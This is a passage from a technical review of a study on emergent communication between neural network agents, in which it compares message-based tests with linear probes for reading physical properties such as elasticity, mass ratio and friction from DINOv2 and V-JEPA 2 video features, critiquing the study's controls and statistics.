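For comparison, Kaszyński trained new senders and receivers directly on the cross-property question. They reached 92.2% with two symbols and 87.5% with a single symbol from an alphabet of 25, though the single-symbol runs varied widely. The frozen sender did slightly better than both, even though it had been trained on a different question.

This shows that the messages can serve a new task, but not that their compositional structure is the reason. Isolating the effect of structure would require a comparison with a frozen sender that uses a holistic code, which the experiment lacks. The small advantage over fresh senders also depends on the choice of frozen sender. In a second experiment, Kaszyński used a different sender with a higher PosDis (0.92), and new receivers got only 89.8% on the cross-property question, below the 92.2% for fresh senders.

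Chaabouni and colleagues compared many frozen codes in a game where the receiver rebuilds a list of attributes. They trained new receivers on messages from each frozen sender, and the receivers learned faster and generalised better when the code was more compositional. For a feed-forward receiver, the type that Kaszyński uses, the rank correlation between PosDis and accuracy on new combinations was 0.50. Their results support the general idea that compositional codes are easier to reuse.

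Reuse in a different physical setting was more limited. Kaszyński froze a sender trained on ramp videos and trained a new receiver on videos of balls dropped straight onto flat ground. The receiver reached 42.3%, against 32.7% with a random sender and 52.6% for direct comparison without messages. The trained sender therefore closed about half of the gap between the random sender and direct comparison, although Kaszyński describes the result as 80% of the ceiling because he does not subtract the random-sender baseline. Compositional senders did 2.8 points better than holistic ones.

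### Reading elasticity from one message

With the second frozen sender, Kaszyński also trained a classifier to name a ball's elasticity level from a single message. It was right 23% of the time on held-out combinations, compared with 20% for guessing. Kaszyński concludes that the messages encode relations between balls rather than absolute values.

That is hard to reconcile with how the game works. A sender sees only its own video, so its message can't depend on the other ball. The receiver compares the two balls, so it needs information about each one separately.

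The result also seems to conflict with the mutual information in the compositional runs, where the first position carried an average of 1.08 about elasticity. One can calculate the accuracy that this much information guarantees. After seeing symbol s, the best guess is the elasticity level with the highest probability, p_max(s). The remaining uncertainty is the average of −ln p over the levels, weighted by their probabilities. Since no level has a probability above p_max(s), this average is at least −ln p_max(s). Rearranging gives

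p_max(s) ≥ exp(−H(e | s))

for each symbol. The accuracy of the best guess is the average of p_max(s) over all symbols. The exponential curve is convex, so the average of exp(−H) is at least exp of minus the average H. It follows that

accuracy ≥ exp(−H(e | message))

with entropy in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, list this as a known bound on the probability of error.

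Kaszyński gives no unit for the 1.08, but whether it is in nats or bits, the best guess must be right far more than 23% of the time. Five equally likely levels have an entropy of 1.61 nats, or 2.32 bits. If the figure is in nats, the remaining uncertainty is 0.53 nats and the best guess must be right at least 59% of the time. If it is in bits, the remaining uncertainty is 1.24 bits, or 0.86 nats, and the best guess must be right at least 42% of the time.

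The 1.08 figure is an average over the compositional runs, whereas the classifier used one particular sender, which could in principle carry much less information about elasticity. However, new receivers given the same messages answered both of the original comparisons correctly for 81.8% of held-out pairs, which requires a good deal of information about each ball. For example, with a crude code that used one symbol for the two lowest elasticity levels and another for the three highest, a receiver that guessed within each group would get 80% of elasticity comparisons right, excluding ties. A classifier could use the same code to name the exact level 40% of the time.

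The held-out combinations may explain the classifier's failure. In training, each friction level occurs with four of the five elasticities, and the held-out balls have the missing one. If the elasticity symbol doesn't fully determine the elasticity, a classifier that also uses the friction symbol will learn to rule out the missing elasticity, which is the correct answer for the held-out balls. The linear probe on code B failed for the same reason. Training the classifier on the elasticity position alone would test this explanation. Without that test, the 23% is not good evidence that the messages lack absolute values.

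### Four senders per video

The largest improvement came from dividing each video among several senders. In the four-agent version, each sender sees two of the eight frames, has its own encoder and sends two symbols. All 80 runs were compositional, with an average PosDis of 0.999 and a held-out accuracy of 98.3%. With three senders per video, all 20 runs were compositional and held-out accuracy was 98.1%.

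Kaszyński attributes this to independent senders having to compress partial views, and reports controls for two other explanations. One is that different senders specialise in different moments, such as the slide and the bounce. When each sender received random frames instead of consecutive ones, accuracy was still 97.3% and all 20 runs were compositional, so the order of the frames is not essential.

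The other explanation is bandwidth, the amount that the senders can transmit about each video. The control for this was a single sender with four symbols. It reached 87.1%, and only 7 of its 20 runs were compositional. Kaszyński calls this condition "matched bandwidth" and concludes that bandwidth is not the cause. But four senders with two symbols each transmit eight symbols, not four:

5⁴ = 625 messages for the single sender

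5⁸ = 390,625 messages for the four senders

The control has half as many symbols, so it can't rule out bandwidth as an explanation. It suggests that bandwidth matters for accuracy, since going from two symbols to four raised the held-out score from 76.7% to 87.1%. (A separate experiment with four symbols gave 82.4%.) The share of compositional runs fell from 54% to 35% with the extra symbols, although with 20 runs this difference could be chance. Bandwidth may therefore explain much of the gain in accuracy and less of the gain in structure, but the obvious control, a single sender with eight symbols, is missing. A control with four senders and one symbol each would show whether several senders help when the total is only four symbols.

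Other work suggests that extra symbols should help. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 25 objects, each with one of five shapes and one of five colours. A holistic binary code needs 5 bits to number the objects, while a compositional one needs 6, with 3 for the shape and 3 for the colour. A compositional code can therefore need a longer message, even though there are fewer separate meanings to store. In the paper's experiments, the smallest networks succeeded only when the channel was wide enough for a compositional code.

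With five possible values per symbol, the two-symbol ramp messages have exactly enough capacity for a compositional code. Networks in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments generally needed spare capacity. In the settings with at least 625 possible inputs, the smallest channel with which training succeeded had on average 5.9 times as many possible messages as inputs.

The four-sender codes also seem to use their extra capacity. Their topographic similarity was 0.79, using Manhattan distances between balls. With the same distances, Code A, which has one symbol per property, scores 0.61, or 0.66 if pairs of videos with the same combination are included. Repeating Code A's symbols would not raise its score. The four-sender codes plausibly score higher because different senders divide the same scale at different points, so that balls with neighbouring levels share more symbols than balls with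 distant ones.

The four-sender accuracy of 98.3% is well above the direct comparison model's 90%, so that model is not an upper limit on what one can extract from DINOv2. Four encoders trained together over 400 passes of the game may simply extract more than one encoder does. Having several senders is also not enough if one of them lacks useful information. In Kaszyński's comparison of several physical and visual domains, the four-agent version in which one sender's input showed the ball only before it moved reached just 88.4%, with much less complete specialisation.

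### Fine-tuning the backbone

The results of a probe and the communication test disagreed most clearly when Kaszyński fine-tuned DINOv2 end to end. In this kind of training, the receiver's error signal passes back through the message and the encoder and updates the backbone's 22 million weights. The 20 fine-tuned runs otherwise had the same set-up as 20 runs with a frozen backbone.

| | Frozen DINOv2 | Fine-tuned DINOv2 |
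|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for elasticity, R² | 0.953 | 0.988 |
| Held-out communication accuracy | 78.0% | 67.8% |
| Compositional runs | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Fine-tuning removed about three quarters of the probe's remaining error variance, yet communication accuracy fell by ten points. The drop in accuracy is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002), but the drop in compositional runs could be. The standard deviation across runs also rose from 5.1 to 9.3 points.

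The fine-tuned backbone has higher probe scores than the other backbone but leads to worse communication, so better linear decodability does not always mean better messages. It is less clear that the cause lies in how the representation organises the properties.

Part of the reason is that a linear probe could already read elasticity well from the frozen backbone. Its R² of 0.953 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.06, and the five levels are 0.2 apart, so it could tell most of them apart. Reading elasticity more accurately would do little to improve performance in the game. The probe scores also cover only elasticity, while communication accuracy requires both the elasticity and friction comparisons to be right, and friction is the subtler property in the videos.

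Kaszyński's explanation is that a frozen backbone forces the structure to form in the messages, whereas a trainable one can "bypass" the bottleneck and fit the training data better. But the receiver still gets only two symbols per video, so no information literally goes around the bottleneck. A trainable backbone can instead learn to sort the 240 training videos into messages by incidental features, in ways that don't carry over to new combinations, which would be ordinary overfitting.

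Fine-tuning often has this effect without any messages. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning with training only a linear readout on ten image datasets with a shift between training and test data. On data like the training data, average accuracy was 85% with fine-tuning and 83% with the linear readout. On the shifted data, it was 59% with fine-tuning and 66% with the linear readout.

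A small case shows the mechanism they describe. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and a network predicts

v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the pretrained weights, both equal to 1, and v is a new readout that starts at 0. In all the training examples, x₂ is 0. If the pretrained weights stay frozen, training moves v to 1, and the network is right about x₂ as well. With fine-tuning, v and b₁ change together until their product is 1. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the difference v² − b₁² stays at its initial value of −1, which leads to v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The weight b₂ has not moved, because no training example involved x₂. The network now fits the training data perfectly but multiplies x₂ by 0.79 instead of 1. The readout has adapted to a changed feature and no longer fits the unchanged one.

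Kumar and colleagues prove that such errors are large when the readout starts from random weights. They found that training the readout first and then fine-tuning largely avoids the problem. In the ramp game, the receivers are reset to random weights every 40 passes, so a fine-tuned backbone repeatedly gets error signals from an untrained receiver, which could make the distortion worse. But the theory concerns test inputs that differ from the training data in directions the training data never covers, and held-out pairings of familiar levels may not differ in that way.

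Two other results support this. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that match images with captions. Fine-tuning clearly improved retrieval on data like the training data, but raised CLIP's score on a separate test of compositional generalisation only from 1.4 to 1.9. Training a small network on top of frozen representations of image patches and words helped much more. *Foundation Models Secretly Understand Neural Network Weights* (2025) used DINOv2 in systems that reconstruct objects and tested them on a class absent from training. Reconstructions were better with a frozen DINOv2 than with a fine-tuned one.

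The experiment also doesn't test the fine-tuned representation by itself. The backbone, sender and receivers all changed together, so the 67.8% is a result of their joint training. To compare the representations, one would have to freeze the fine-tuned backbone, start a new game on it, and apply probes for both properties to the same held-out videos. If the probes did well and the new game still failed, the case for a difference in organisation would be much stronger.

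Messages can have a nearly perfect structure score and still be of little use. One fine-tuned run had a PosDis of 0.993 but a held-out accuracy of only 33.7%. Kaszyński takes this to mean that the backbone found a compositional breakdown of the videos that was irrelevant to the task. Both positions may instead have tracked the same property. PosDis would then be close to 1, but the receiver would have to guess the other comparison, which would limit its accuracy to about 50%.

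### Class identity in CIFAR-100

In another experiment, the messages did not convey information that was available in a frozen backbone. CIFAR-100 is a collection of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. Kaszyński gave a sender the DINOv2 representation of one photograph, and the receiver had to choose the matching class from five candidates. The sender and receiver trained on 80 classes and were tested on the other 20. The wrong candidates came from the same broader group as the right one, which made the choice harder.

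The receiver was right 27.5% of the time on the new classes, compared with 20% for guessing. Choosing the candidate with the most similar DINOv2 representation was right 50.2% of the time. The backbone therefore contained usable information about classes it had no labels for, and the communication test mostly failed to detect it. Failed communication, like a failed probe, is weak evidence that a representation lacks some piece of information.

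Comparisons of continuous properties worked better on the same photographs. For brightness and saturation, the receiver got both comparisons right 75.9% of the time. Chance is 25% for two yes-or-no questions, though Kaszyński lists it as 50%. With six properties, the receiver got all six comparisons right 40.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% by guessing. The paper concludes that compositional codes emerge for continuous properties, while games about categories encourage senders to memorise a code for each class.

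The two tasks also differ in what they held out. The comparison games held out 20% of the photographs, so they tested new images with familiar levels of brightness and saturation. The category game held out whole classes. A sender that had memorised a symbol for each level would still pass the comparison test, but one that had memorised a symbol for each class would fail the category test.

The continuous codes were not clearly compositional either. On Kaszyński's specialisation ratio, where 1 means complete specialisation, the two-property messages scored 0.50 and the six-property messages scored 0.20, which the paper describes as fully distributed. With two properties, messages with several positions were only one point more accurate than holistic ones.

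Messages about categories can also work for new classes. *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (2021) reports that two networks trained to identify images through messages could communicate about types of object they had not seen in training. Mahaut et al., in *Referential Communication in Heterogeneous Communities of Pre-Trained Visual Deep Networks*, found that different pretrained vision networks could develop a shared code that worked to some extent for unseen categories. The CIFAR-100 failure is therefore probably due more to this particular game, with its 80 training classes and closely related candidates, than to a general limit on messages about categories.

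## The collision experiment: probes and messages on the same video features

A single frame of the ramp videos can reveal some of the physics, because it may show how high a ball has bounced. Kaszyński therefore made a second set of videos, of colliding balls, in which the properties should show only in movement. Kaszyński ran these videos through two kinds of backbone, one trained on images and one on video. For the video backbone, the paper also reports ordinary linear probes, which can be compared directly with the messages.

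### Two balls that look the same

Each video lasts two seconds and has 48 frames. Ball A moves in at 1.5 to 2.5 metres per second and hits ball B, which is at rest. The balls have the same size, colour and material. The hidden properties are the mass ratio r, which is B's mass divided by A's and runs from 1 to 5, and the collision's elasticity e, which runs from 0.1 to 0.9. There are 24 videos for each of the 25 combinations of r and e, or 600 in total. Five combinations (120 videos) are held out for testing, and the other 480 videos are used for training.

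In an ideal head-on collision without friction, two laws connect these properties to the motion. Let v be A's speed before the collision, and v_A and v_B the velocities afterwards. Momentum is conserved, and e is the speed at which the balls separate divided by the speed at which they met:

v = v_A + r·v_B

v_B − v_A = e·v

Rearranging gives

e = (v_B − v_A) / v

r = (v − v_A) / v_B

Both formulas need velocities from before and after the impact. B's speed after the impact is not enough on its own, because it equals v(1 + e)/(1 + r) and different collisions can give the same value. For example, B leaves at 1 metre per second after a hit at 2 metres per second with r = 2 and e = 0.5, and also after a hit at about 1.8 metres per second with r = 1 and e = 0.1.

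A single frame contains no velocity. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) bases a test on this fact by rendering two states that differ only in whether the velocity is v or −v. The objects are in the same places in both pictures, so a vector computed from one picture is the same for both states. Velocity can still be recovered with DINOv2, because it turns each of 24 frames into a separate vector and the small encoder trained on top can compare the objects' positions across frames. V-JEPA 2 processes all 48 frames together and returns vectors for 24 moments, so these may already contain velocity information before they reach the encoder.

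A single frame may still contain some information about the restitution e. After the impact, the distance between the balls grows at the rate e·v. Since e varies ninefold and v by less than a factor of two, a late frame with widely separated balls probably comes from an elastic collision.

### The backbones compared

The small DINOv2 has 22 million weights and V-JEPA 2 has 304 million, so Kaszyński added a large DINOv2 that also has 304 million. The table's direct reader, which the paper calls an oracle, is the direct comparison model from the encoder's pretraining and works without messages. All accuracies are for held-out combinations.

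| | V-JEPA 2 | DINOv2 small | DINOv2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reader | 88.0% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| One sender per video | 75.0% | 73.4% | not reported |
| Four senders per video | 87.4% | 77.7% | 74.6% |
| Compositional runs, four senders | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| PosDis, four senders | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

With four senders per video, messages and the direct reader give similar results. V-JEPA 2 leads the small DINOv2 by 9.3 points with the reader and by 9.7 points with messages. The reader's errors with DINOv2 are mostly about mass. It got 95.0% of restitution comparisons right but only 84.2% of mass-ratio comparisons. On the ramp, DINOv2 leads V-JEPA 2 instead, by 98.3% to 95.1% with four senders and by about 90% to 86.5% with the reader. The two tests rank the backbones the same way on both sets of videos, and neither backbone is better at every kind of physics.

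The agreement between the tests is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the tests are not independent. The senders start from the reader's encoder, so a backbone that produces a poor reader also gives the senders a poor starting point.

The paper describes 87.4% as 99.3% of the ceiling set by the reader's 88.0%. But the reader's accuracy is not a ceiling, as the ramp results showed for DINOv2 and also for V-JEPA 2, whose four-sender messages beat the reader by 8.6 points.

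#### A difference that short messages hide

With one sender per video, the gap between the backbones shrinks to 1.6 points in V-JEPA 2's favor, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13). With 20 runs for each backbone, the results rule out a gap of nine points but not one of three.

Kaszyński attributes this to bandwidth, since a two-symbol message is too short for the richer features to make a difference. In principle, 25 messages can name all 25 combinations, and a perfect code would answer every comparison, but the senders' estimates are uncertain. A sender whose estimate doesn't separate a mass ratio of 3 from one of 4 still has to pick a symbol, and it has no spare symbol to signal the uncertainty. V-JEPA 2 scores 13 points lower with these short messages than with the reader, and DINOv2 scores five points lower. Someone who ran only this version of the game would conclude that the two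 backbones were equally informative about collisions, which the reader's scores contradict.

#### A difference that the reader misses

The two sizes of DINOv2 show the opposite case. The reader scores almost the same with both (78.7% and 77.3%), but all 20 runs with the small version were compositional, compared with only 13 of 20 with the large one. If both sizes were equally likely to produce compositional codes, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

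This is the study's best evidence that a communication test can detect something that accuracy without a bottleneck does not, though it is less certain what the test detects. The large DINOv2 outputs 1,024 numbers per frame and the small one 384, so the encoder on top of the large one has more weights to fit to the same 480 videos, and that alone may lead training towards mixed codes. But the width of the vectors can't be the whole explanation, because V-JEPA 2 also outputs 1,024 numbers and was compositional in every run. The large DINOv2 may represent motion in a less convenient form, but only a further experiment could distinguish that from a difficulty in training. The paper also gives no linear probe scores for either DINOv2 on these videos, so it doesn't show that linear probes would have missed the difference.

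Kaszyński also concludes in the discussion that V-JEPA 2 supports compositional communication about collisions "while DINOv2 does not", but the paper's table contradicts this. Messages from the small DINOv2 were compositional in every run, with a PosDis of 0.90, and those from the large one were compositional in most runs. DINOv2's collision messages were, however, less accurate than V-JEPA 2's.

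#### How much is due to training on video

According to the paper, its controls show "definitively" that V-JEPA 2's lead comes from pretraining on video. The control with the large DINOv2 does rule out the number of weights as the cause. A second control gave the small DINOv2 all 48 frames, and accuracy fell from 77.7% to 71.6%. Kaszyński attributes the drop to noise from the extra frames. Another possible reason is that the frames are closer together in time, so the balls move less between them and a filter spanning a few frames has less motion to detect.

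Kaszyński also describes the lead as holding "even at matched scale and frame count", with an effect size of 6.53. No run matched both, since the large DINOv2 had 24 frames and the 48-frame control used the small model. Dividing the 15.8-point difference by the standard deviation across runs gives an effect size of about 4.7, not 6.53, though the lead is very large on either figure.

Another difference is that the encoder gets a single summary vector per frame from DINOv2 but an average over 256 regions of the picture from V-JEPA 2. The summary vector may drop exact positions that the vectors for individual regions keep. In the four-sender game, a DINOv2 sender gets six of the 24 frames, which can't reveal the mass ratio if they all come before the impact. A V-JEPA 2 sender also gets six time steps, but the backbone has computed each of them with access to the whole video. This matters for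 the claim that compositional codes arise because every sender has only a partial view, since V-JEPA 2's senders did not strictly have partial views and their codes were still compositional in all 20 runs.

*CALIPER* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) shows how much a gap like this depends on the scene and the amount of data. In its simulated task, a puck twice hits a box of unknown mass and friction, and a linear readout must predict how far the box will slide after a third hit.

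| R² on new episodes | Fixed camera, empty table | Varied camera, lighting and clutter |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 |
| DINOv2 | 0.980 | 0.673 |
| Network with random weights | 0.977 | 0.476 |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 |

With a fixed camera, the box's position in the picture reveals its displacement, and almost any set of features preserves that position, so the readout did not need anything the backbone had learned in training. In the varied scene, the random network did no better than the puck's speed alone, which gives 0.514, while V-JEPA 2 kept nearly all its accuracy. This supports the view that V-JEPA 2 has an advantage on collisions, but the number of examples also matters. With 75 training episodes in the simple scene, V-JEPA 2 scored 0.876 and DINOv2 0.720, but the gap almost closed with the full 2,000 episodes. Part of the gap on Kaszyński's 480 training videos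 may also reflect how many examples it takes to learn to read the features. Kaszyński's paper gives no score for an untrained network on its collision videos, so it is hard to tell how much of DINOv2's 78.7% comes from what DINOv2 learned.

### Linear probes and messages side by side

Kaszyński reports results for probes and messages on two tasks, using V-JEPA 2 features of the collision videos. The first task is the comparison game, and the second is predicting from one video whether ball B's speed after the impact is above the median. To test the messages on the second task, Kaszyński froze the senders from the game and trained a new predictor on their messages.

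| | Comparing two collisions | Predicting B's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 92.6% | 95.2% |
| Nonlinear probe | 93.6% | 94.4% |
| Messages from four senders | 87.4% | 88.7% |

A linear probe can compare two videos because the difference of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. If w·h predicts the mass ratio from one video's representation h, then w·h₁ − w·h₂ is positive when the first video has the higher ratio. A small nonlinear network scored only a point higher, so V-JEPA 2 encodes these properties almost linearly.

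#### Do the accuracies measure the same thing?

The linear probe scores 92.6%, higher than the direct reader's 88.0%, which is odd because the reader has a more flexible encoder. The scoring may explain the gap. Each pair of videos comes with two questions, one about mass and one about restitution, and the main ramp results count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. The reader's collision score seems to follow the same rule, since its separate accuracies with DINOv2 multiply to 0.950 × 0.842 = 80%, close to the reported 78.7%. The paper doesn't state the rule for the probe's score.

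Suppose the 92.6% is instead an average over single questions. A reader that gets both answers right for 88.0% of pairs makes one or two mistakes on each of the other 12%, so its accuracy per question is between 88% and 94%. The same calculation gives between 87.4% and 93.7% for the messages, so all three methods could be equally accurate. But if the 92.6% also requires both answers to be right, the linear probe is about five points better than the messages and clearly above the supposed ceiling. The evidence doesn't show which reading is correct, so we can't use the comparison task to measure how much accuracy is lost by using messages.

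Outcome prediction doesn't have this problem, because each video poses one yes-or-no question. There the linear probe beats the messages by 6.5 points.

#### What eight symbols leave out

The eight symbols that the four senders transmit about one video carry at most

8 × log₂ 5 = 18.6 bits

Naming one of 25 combinations takes 4.6 bits. Kaszyński describes the messages as a 25-fold compression, comparing the 1,024 numbers in the features with the 40 entries of the eight one-hot symbols. The compression is much stronger when measured in bits, because even at 16 bits per number the features take up 16,384 bits, about 880 times the 18.6 bits in a message.

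The paper attributes the messages' shortfall on outcomes to the conversion of features into discrete symbols. A more specific reason is likely that B's speed, v(1 + e)/(1 + r), depends on A's incoming speed v, and the comparison game did not reward the senders for transmitting v. Suppose a predictor must judge whether B's speed exceeds its median, and is given e and r exactly but not v, which is spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second. The median is then about 0.75 metres per second. When the balls have equal mass, B always leaves faster than this, so the predictor can always be right. When r = 3 and e = 0.5, B exceeds the median only if v is more than 2 metres per second, so the predictor can do no better than chance. Over all 25 combinations of e and r, the best possible predictor is right about 90% of the time.

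For the five held-out combinations alone, the figure could be well below 80% or as high as 100%, depending on which five they are, so the calculation doesn't prove that the missing speed explains the shortfall. But it shows that even perfect messages about e and r could fall short by this much without any loss from discretisation.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Kaszyński gave a predictor the frozen message together with a velocity, to imitate a planner predicting what would happen if A came in faster. Accuracy was 91.5% on new combinations of velocity and properties, compared with 92.4% with the full features, so the messages were almost as good as the features when the speed was supplied separately.

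The paper also reports that predictions changed in the right direction when the velocity changed and the message stayed the same, with a correlation of 0.78. This is stronger evidence about the predictor than about the messages, since any predictor trained on these collisions could learn that a faster impact sends B off faster. A more relevant result is the useful but modest separation between message positions. The positions for mass ratio did 3 to 5 points better than those for restitution on outcomes that depend on mass, and the reverse was true for outcomes that depend on restitution.

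On outcome prediction, messages from V-JEPA 2 scored 88.7%, compared with 78.5% for those from the small DINOv2. The reported effect size of 10.5 overstates how well established this difference is, because Kaszyński froze the best senders for each backbone and repeated only the predictor's training. The small spread across runs therefore doesn't include the variation between senders.

### Continuous messages

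Kaszyński replaced each discrete symbol with five continuous numbers between −1 and 1 to see what the symbols contribute. The four senders transmitted 40 numbers per video, the same length as the one-hot message but without its limit of 18.6 bits. Accuracy on the comparison task was about the same. Discrete symbols therefore reduce accuracy little on the task they were trained for, and the remaining errors probably arise before the message is formed.

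The selectivity score measures structure by blanking one sender's entire message, a block of ten numbers, and checking whether predictions of one property get worse than predictions of the other. Discrete messages scored 0.807 and continuous ones 0.722. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with what the two have in common, since each sender fills its own block whether its messages are discrete or continuous. Because a block covers both of a sender's message positions, the score can't show whether discreteness separates properties within one sender's message.

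Training was more reliable with discrete messages than with continuous ones. Five of the 20 continuous runs collapsed, while none of the discrete runs did. It is unclear from the paper whether the continuous average includes the collapsed runs, which could have lowered it.

### What other probes find inside V-JEPA 2

The collision study uses only the output of V-JEPA 2. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained linear probes on every layer. One task was to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes or changes shape. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose sharply to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and then declined towards the output.

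In simple videos of one moving ball, its speed was readable from the early layers, but its direction became reliably readable only at the same one-third point. A collision study that used middle layers might therefore get better scores from V-JEPA 2, but Joseph and colleagues did not test contact between objects. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) sampled four depths and mostly got their best V-JEPA 2 results from the last layer.

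To study how the information is arranged, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe for direction of motion, removed the component it used from the activations, and repeated this on what was left until no probe could read the direction. In layers about a third of the way through the model, this took roughly 40 to 50 rounds. Changing the activations along one probe's component barely altered the decoded direction, leaving an error of more than 80 degrees, while changing all the components together brought the error below half a degree. V-JEPA 2 therefore doesn't store direction in a single place that one could read or overwrite.

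The collision senders nonetheless produced messages with a PosDis of 0.96 from the same family of backbone. This makes it more plausible that the senders and their training created the neat division of properties among message positions, although it is not a direct test because the properties differ. A property can also be spread over dozens of components and still be separate from another property. In V-JEPA 2, the components for direction overlapped with those for judging impossible videos no more than randomly chosen components would.

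#### How much depends on the readout

Probe scores for V-JEPA 2 vary widely with the type of probe. Punzo and colleagues used pairs of very similar videos, one plausible and one not, and counted a pair as correct only if both judgements were right, so guessing would score 25%. A linear probe on averaged features scored 47.9%, a nonlinear probe on the same average scored 86.3%, and a probe that could attend to separate places and moments scored 94.4%. For collision properties, however, linear and nonlinear probes scored within a point of each other.

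A probe score on averaged features can reflect the averaging as much as the backbone. When Mehta and Baviskar joined the vectors of separate frames end to end instead of averaging them, a friction probe's score on a network with random weights rose from 0.36 to 0.67, but the network's usefulness for predicting the slide did not change.

Contact force is harder to predict. Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026), in *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, probed 13 models on real videos of manipulation with force measurements. Their probe applied the same weighted sum to each region of the picture and took the highest result as the predicted force. For most models, the probe could detect when contact occurred but not measure how strong it was. V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of V-JEPA 2, did best, but its features explained at most 17% of the variation in force. A backbone's success on simulated collisions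 is therefore a poor guide to whether its features reveal force in real ones.

None of these probes shows what the network itself does with the information. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) comes closer by testing the predictions of V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. It measures how far the model's prediction of how a video's representation will continue is from the representation of what actually follows. The error was consistently larger for videos that broke the laws of physics. This test needs no trained readout, but it doesn't show whether the model has separate representations of quantities such as mass and restitution.

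### Real footage

Kaszyński also ran the game on Physics 101, a collection of real videos of 101 objects with measured masses. The main test used 206 videos in which an object hangs from a spring and its weight determines how far the spring stretches. The game required comparing only mass. With two-agent messages based on V-JEPA 2, the comparison was correct for 85.6% of pairs of objects absent from training, whereas guessing would give 50%.

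Size and material are both clues to mass, so accuracy could come from appearance alone. After Kaszyński removed the part of mass that volume predicts, accuracy was still 80.1%. With held-out objects from familiar materials, it was 85.0%. Messages based on a single frame from DINOv2 reached 72.9%, and Kaszyński attributes the difference to motion. Motion probably helps, but this control changes the backbone as well as the number of frames. A fairer control would use V-JEPA 2 with a still image.

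Probes on the same collection show that the benefit of video depends on the physics. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the mass of an object on a spring, V-JEPA 2 scored 0.905 and a single DINOv2 frame scored 0.819. For objects sliding down a ramp, the single frame scored higher, with 0.817 against V-JEPA 2's 0.727. In an ideal slide, acceleration doesn't depend on mass, so motion provides little information about mass and appearance is the better clue.

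A classifier could identify an object's mass level from one frozen message 69.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing, but its material only 15.4% of the time, against 11%. The game rewarded information about mass, and the messages left out most other information. A probe on the backbone could not have shown this, because it measures what information is available rather than what a trained code keeps. The result for mass is also further evidence against Kaszyński's conclusion from the ramp game that messages encode only relations between objects.

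The evidence for composition is weaker in real footage. In the spring videos, blanking the message from the agent that carried more information about mass lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, and blanking the other agent's message lowered it by 2.1. Accuracy stayed above 80% in both cases, so each agent's message contained much of the answer. Because the agents had only one property to communicate, this result can't show that different properties are encoded in different parts of the message.

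A better test used falling objects, with mass and restitution as the two properties. Kaszyński estimated restitution from the height of the bounce.

| Agents | Both comparisons right | Compositional runs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50.8% | 2 of 10 |
| Two | 55.0% | 3 of 10 |
| Four | 52.8% | 9 of 10 |

As in the ramp experiment, adding agents made compositional codes far more common, but here accuracy hardly changed. So on real footage too, agents can do about as well at the task without a compositional code.

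#### Moving a trained code to new videos

The frozen collision senders produced messages that could be reused for a new question about familiar videos, but they did not transfer to CoPhy, another collection of videos about physical interactions. On CoPhy, six of the eight message positions used the same symbol for every video. At most two positions varied, so a message could carry no more than 4.6 bits, out of a possible 18.6. A predictor trained on these messages got 67.6% of outcomes right, against 50% for guessing.

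Probes can fail in the same way. In *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained readouts more flexible than a linear probe on frozen V-JEPA 2 features from simulated videos, then tested them on real videos. For deciding which of two videos had more friction, the AUC fell from 0.97 on simulated videos to 0.48 on real ones, which is no better than guessing. Further training on real videos of other objects and surfaces raised the AUC on real videos to 0.87, so the features did contain usable information about friction in real scenes.

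Results also depended on whether the question asked for a comparison or an exact value. For elasticity, comparisons between real videos had an AUC of 0.99, but the correlation between predicted and true values was only 0.37. A readout can rank two bouncing balls by elasticity without reliably estimating the value for either, so success in a comparison game doesn't guarantee that a probe for exact values will succeed on the same features.

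## Linear probes on trained and untrained vision models

A linear probe can read a property well even from a network with random weights, as the sliding-box task with a fixed camera showed. Alain and Bengio found the same effect in 2016 in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Before any training, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through its random layers.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy can show that a probe's success does not depend on training. Linear probes can read chemical properties from the activations of SynFlowNet, a network that designs drug molecules from purchasable parts. But in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), A S, Ranasinghe and Tam found that probes did essentially as well on an untrained copy, with scores for drug-likeness differing by only 0.005. The information came from the description of the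 atoms at the input and the way the network combines them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should use untrained networks as a null hypothesis, and count a probe's score as evidence only if it beats the score on those networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish.

### Why random features can be enough

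Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain the effect with an older result about random features. A random feature is a function of the input with randomly drawn settings, such as cos(w·x + b) with random w and b. An untrained network outputs hundreds of comparable features. Write ψ_ω for the feature with settings ω, and suppose that a property z equals an average over all possible features, each multiplied by some number β(ω):

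z(x) = E_ω[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)]

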